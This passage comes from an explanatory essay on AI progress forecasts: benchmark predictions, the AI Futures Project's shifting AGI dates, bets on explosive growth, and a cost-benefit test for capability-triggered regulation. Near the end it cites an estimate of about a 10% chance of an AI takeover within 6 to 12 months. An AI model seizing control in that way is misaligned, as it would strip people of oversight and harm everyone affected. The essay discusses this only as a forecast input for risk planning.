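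How accurate earlier forecasts look also depends on which ones are scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, but the result was 72.6%, and they were 20 points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. These forecasters were also too low on average, but by much less than Todd's panel. On FrontierMath, they expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected a year later.

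A list of famous predictions supports nearly the opposite conclusion. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely to be wrong than those of a typical expert.

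One prediction that the Ledger scores as false fits Todd's rule of thumb well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025, and by 2026 Narayanan was reporting that AI wrote almost all the code at many companies. Someone planning around AI would have done better to treat the prediction as a year early than to ignore it.

Success in forecasting benchmarks is also weak evidence of skill in forecasting social change. A benchmark has a fixed scale, frequent results and a recent trend to extend, whereas nobody has seen an economy absorb AI that can do most work. The correct forecasts about GDP don't demonstrate this skill either, because it was easy to predict no large change by 2026. *AI 2027* predicted this, and so did Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with it about nearly everything that comes afterwards.

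Forecasters who correct for past underestimates can also overshoot. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. A month later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called that forecast far too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November tests put the figure at about a working week, near the top of the January range and well short of the revised guess. The November tests used different tasks and the year was not over, so 100 hours could still prove right. But this record doesn't justify moving every forecast earlier.

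### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecast revisions, so readers can follow how two forecasters responded to evidence over several years. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for AGI, which they now define as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
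|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (Kokotajlo early in the year, Lifland in July) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in its spring update. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates much earlier again. Lifland's date moved later by four years in the nine months after *AI 2027* appeared, then earlier by several years in the next ten months.

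Lifland moved his forecast later in July 2025, after correcting errors in the group's model and taking account of METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. By April 2026, METR's newer tests and models such as Claude Opus 4.6 suggested earlier dates. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years to automate coding at a leading company, and he lowered that to one year, AI Futures Project reported.

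A forecaster should change a date when the evidence changes, so these revisions don't discredit the group. But they show how much a few months of results can change its dates, which is a reason not to treat the November forecast as final.

Newspapers made the changes look bigger than they were. When the dates moved later, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". According to AI Futures Project, The Guardian and other outlets had compared 2027, the year the group once thought most likely, with a newer median. A median is the date by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened. If the event might come soon but might also take many decades, the most likely single year comes well before the median.

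The group's August forecasts for Automated Coder, its milestone for automating software engineering, have this shape. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives three dates for each forecaster.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

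These three people work together, share a model and look at the same data. Their early dates fall within five months of each other, but their late dates are 40 years apart. They agree that the milestone might be close and disagree about how long it could take if it isn't.

### Forecasts in December 2026

Leaders at Google DeepMind give some of the earliest dates. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October 2026 that the company's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. In late November another co-founder, Shane Legg, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to the news site Digg. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Sarma and colleagues found that the expected wait for AGI on the forecasting platform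 Metaculus had fallen from 50 years to five, counting from 2025.

Panels asked about society give much calmer forecasts. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that about 80% of each group the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed thought little would change between 2026 and the end of 2030.

In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises to at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 60 ÷ (60 + 240), or 20%.

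Measuring from the previous peak keeps a recovery from counting as growth. If output per person fell by 10% in a recession and then rose by 17% in a year, it would end only about 5% above the old peak, so MacAskill's side would not win. The terms also exclude AI systems from the population, in case official statistics start to count them.

This bet dates from August 2026, when both sides knew how capable AI had become. We could have learned little about today's models from a bet made in 2023 or earlier. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a later version with larger stakes for Moll, in which Dwarkesh Patel has joined MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson supports Moll. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a longer-running wager between Ted Sanders and Erdil's former colleague Matthew Barnett.

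| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About one in three within a year, if developers don't slow down |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development much |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", roughly AI that can do the cognitive tasks an ordinary person can | 65% before 2028 |
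| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | By about 2029 |
| Metaculus | AI that passes a fixed set of tests, some involving robots | About 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation of work | Median of 2040 |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median of 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | Median of 2116 |
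| Forecasting Research Institute's respondents | The world at the end of 2030 looks much like 2026 | About 80% of each group expect this |
| *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* | American output per person at least 15% above its earlier peak within a year, by the end of 2033 | Break-even chance of 20% |
| *Explosive Growth Bet* | World output or energy use more than 30% above its earlier yearly peak, by 2043 | Barnett says yes, Sanders says no |

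The dates in this table can't be averaged, and subtracting one from another doesn't measure disagreement. Moll's position on growth shows why.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas write that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue. But they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in rich countries within 10 to 15 years, and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. Moll's side of the bet is therefore consistent with every early date in the top half of the table.

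Someone can consistently give TED-AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2031 and growth of 15% by 2033 only a 20% chance. If they think such growth is impossible without TED-AI, they must believe that TED-AI would lead to it in time in only one case out of three (0.2 ÷ 0.6).

Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, so a government halting training would not prove its forecast wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording the definition of the same event can shift survey medians by 10 to 15 years. Between two surveys about a year apart, the surveyed researchers' median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, although nothing that happened in that year could have shown what the 22nd century will be like.

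### Preparing before the date is known

Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should treat very capable AI in the same way, because being unprepared could cost far more than preparing too early. Preparation is worthwhile if:

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that very capable AI arrives early, L is the loss that preparation would avoid if it did, and C is the cost of preparing now. A small p can be enough to justify preparing now if L is much larger than C.

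Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives one input for an example. Experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, a figure that already combines the chance of early arrival with the chance that it goes badly. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $34 trillion, about a year of American output, and that preparation would prevent one catastrophe in ten. The expected benefit is:

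0.003 × 0.1 × $34 trillion ≈ $10 billion

On these assumptions, a programme of testing, security and emergency planning is worth up to $10 billion, a little over 1% of what companies in the United States spend each year on data centres and their equipment. With Christiano's figure of about 10% for an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, the same programme would be worth $340 billion. The one-in-ten success rate is invented, and the result is as sensitive to it as to the probability of a catastrophe.

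That sensitivity is a weakness of the argument. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular policy would change the outcome. A badly aimed rule might prevent no loss, and then even a very high p would not justify it. Preparation may also come too late, since a law that takes two years to pass can't help if TED-AI arrives in 2027.

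A rule can cost much more than the money budgeted for it. One that lowered American output by 0.1% for one year would cost $34 billion, more than three times the benefit in the example. It could also delay new medicines, or protect large companies from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. The inequality therefore supports cheap measures, such as better security and independent testing, even if the probability of disaster is fairly low. Broad restrictions need either a much higher probability of disaster or good evidence that they would work.

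Experts can also lose credibility if they call for urgent action because they expect AI to transform the world by 2027, and it doesn't. Officials may then ignore the next warning. The headlines about a "delayed" apocalypse suggest this is already a problem, even though the AI Futures Project had repeatedly said it was uncertain about the year.

Governments can reduce both costs by writing rules that take effect only when AI reaches a stated capability. Sarma and colleagues propose two milestones that should make planners reconsider their assumptions: AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or it substantially automates more than half of AI research. A law could use milestones of the same kind. If q is the chance of reaching the milestone and K is the cost of writing the rule and measuring progress, the test becomes:

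p × L > K + q × C

With a one-in-ten chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 and K at $1 billion, the expected cost of the $34 billion rule falls to $4.4 billion, less than half the $10 billion benefit. If progress is slow, the rule never takes effect, and nobody has to defend a date that turned out to be wrong. This assumes that AI can't cause the catastrophe before it reaches the milestone, so the main task is choosing the milestone well.

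Measuring it is also hard. For example, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold in its own policy, because they haven't seen most of the evidence. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share such data unless their competitors do too, and suggest that governments or the industry agree on common measurements.

There may be little warning before AI reaches a milestone. If the 50% time horizon is one working week and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches three weeks in under six months. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads also rose steeply within six months. Companies can't build secure data centres that quickly, and governments can't hire and train inspectors that quickly, so this work has to start before anyone knows whether the early dates are right. Help for displaced workers can wait longer, and Sarma and colleagues suggest tying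 it to observed job losses and productivity changes.
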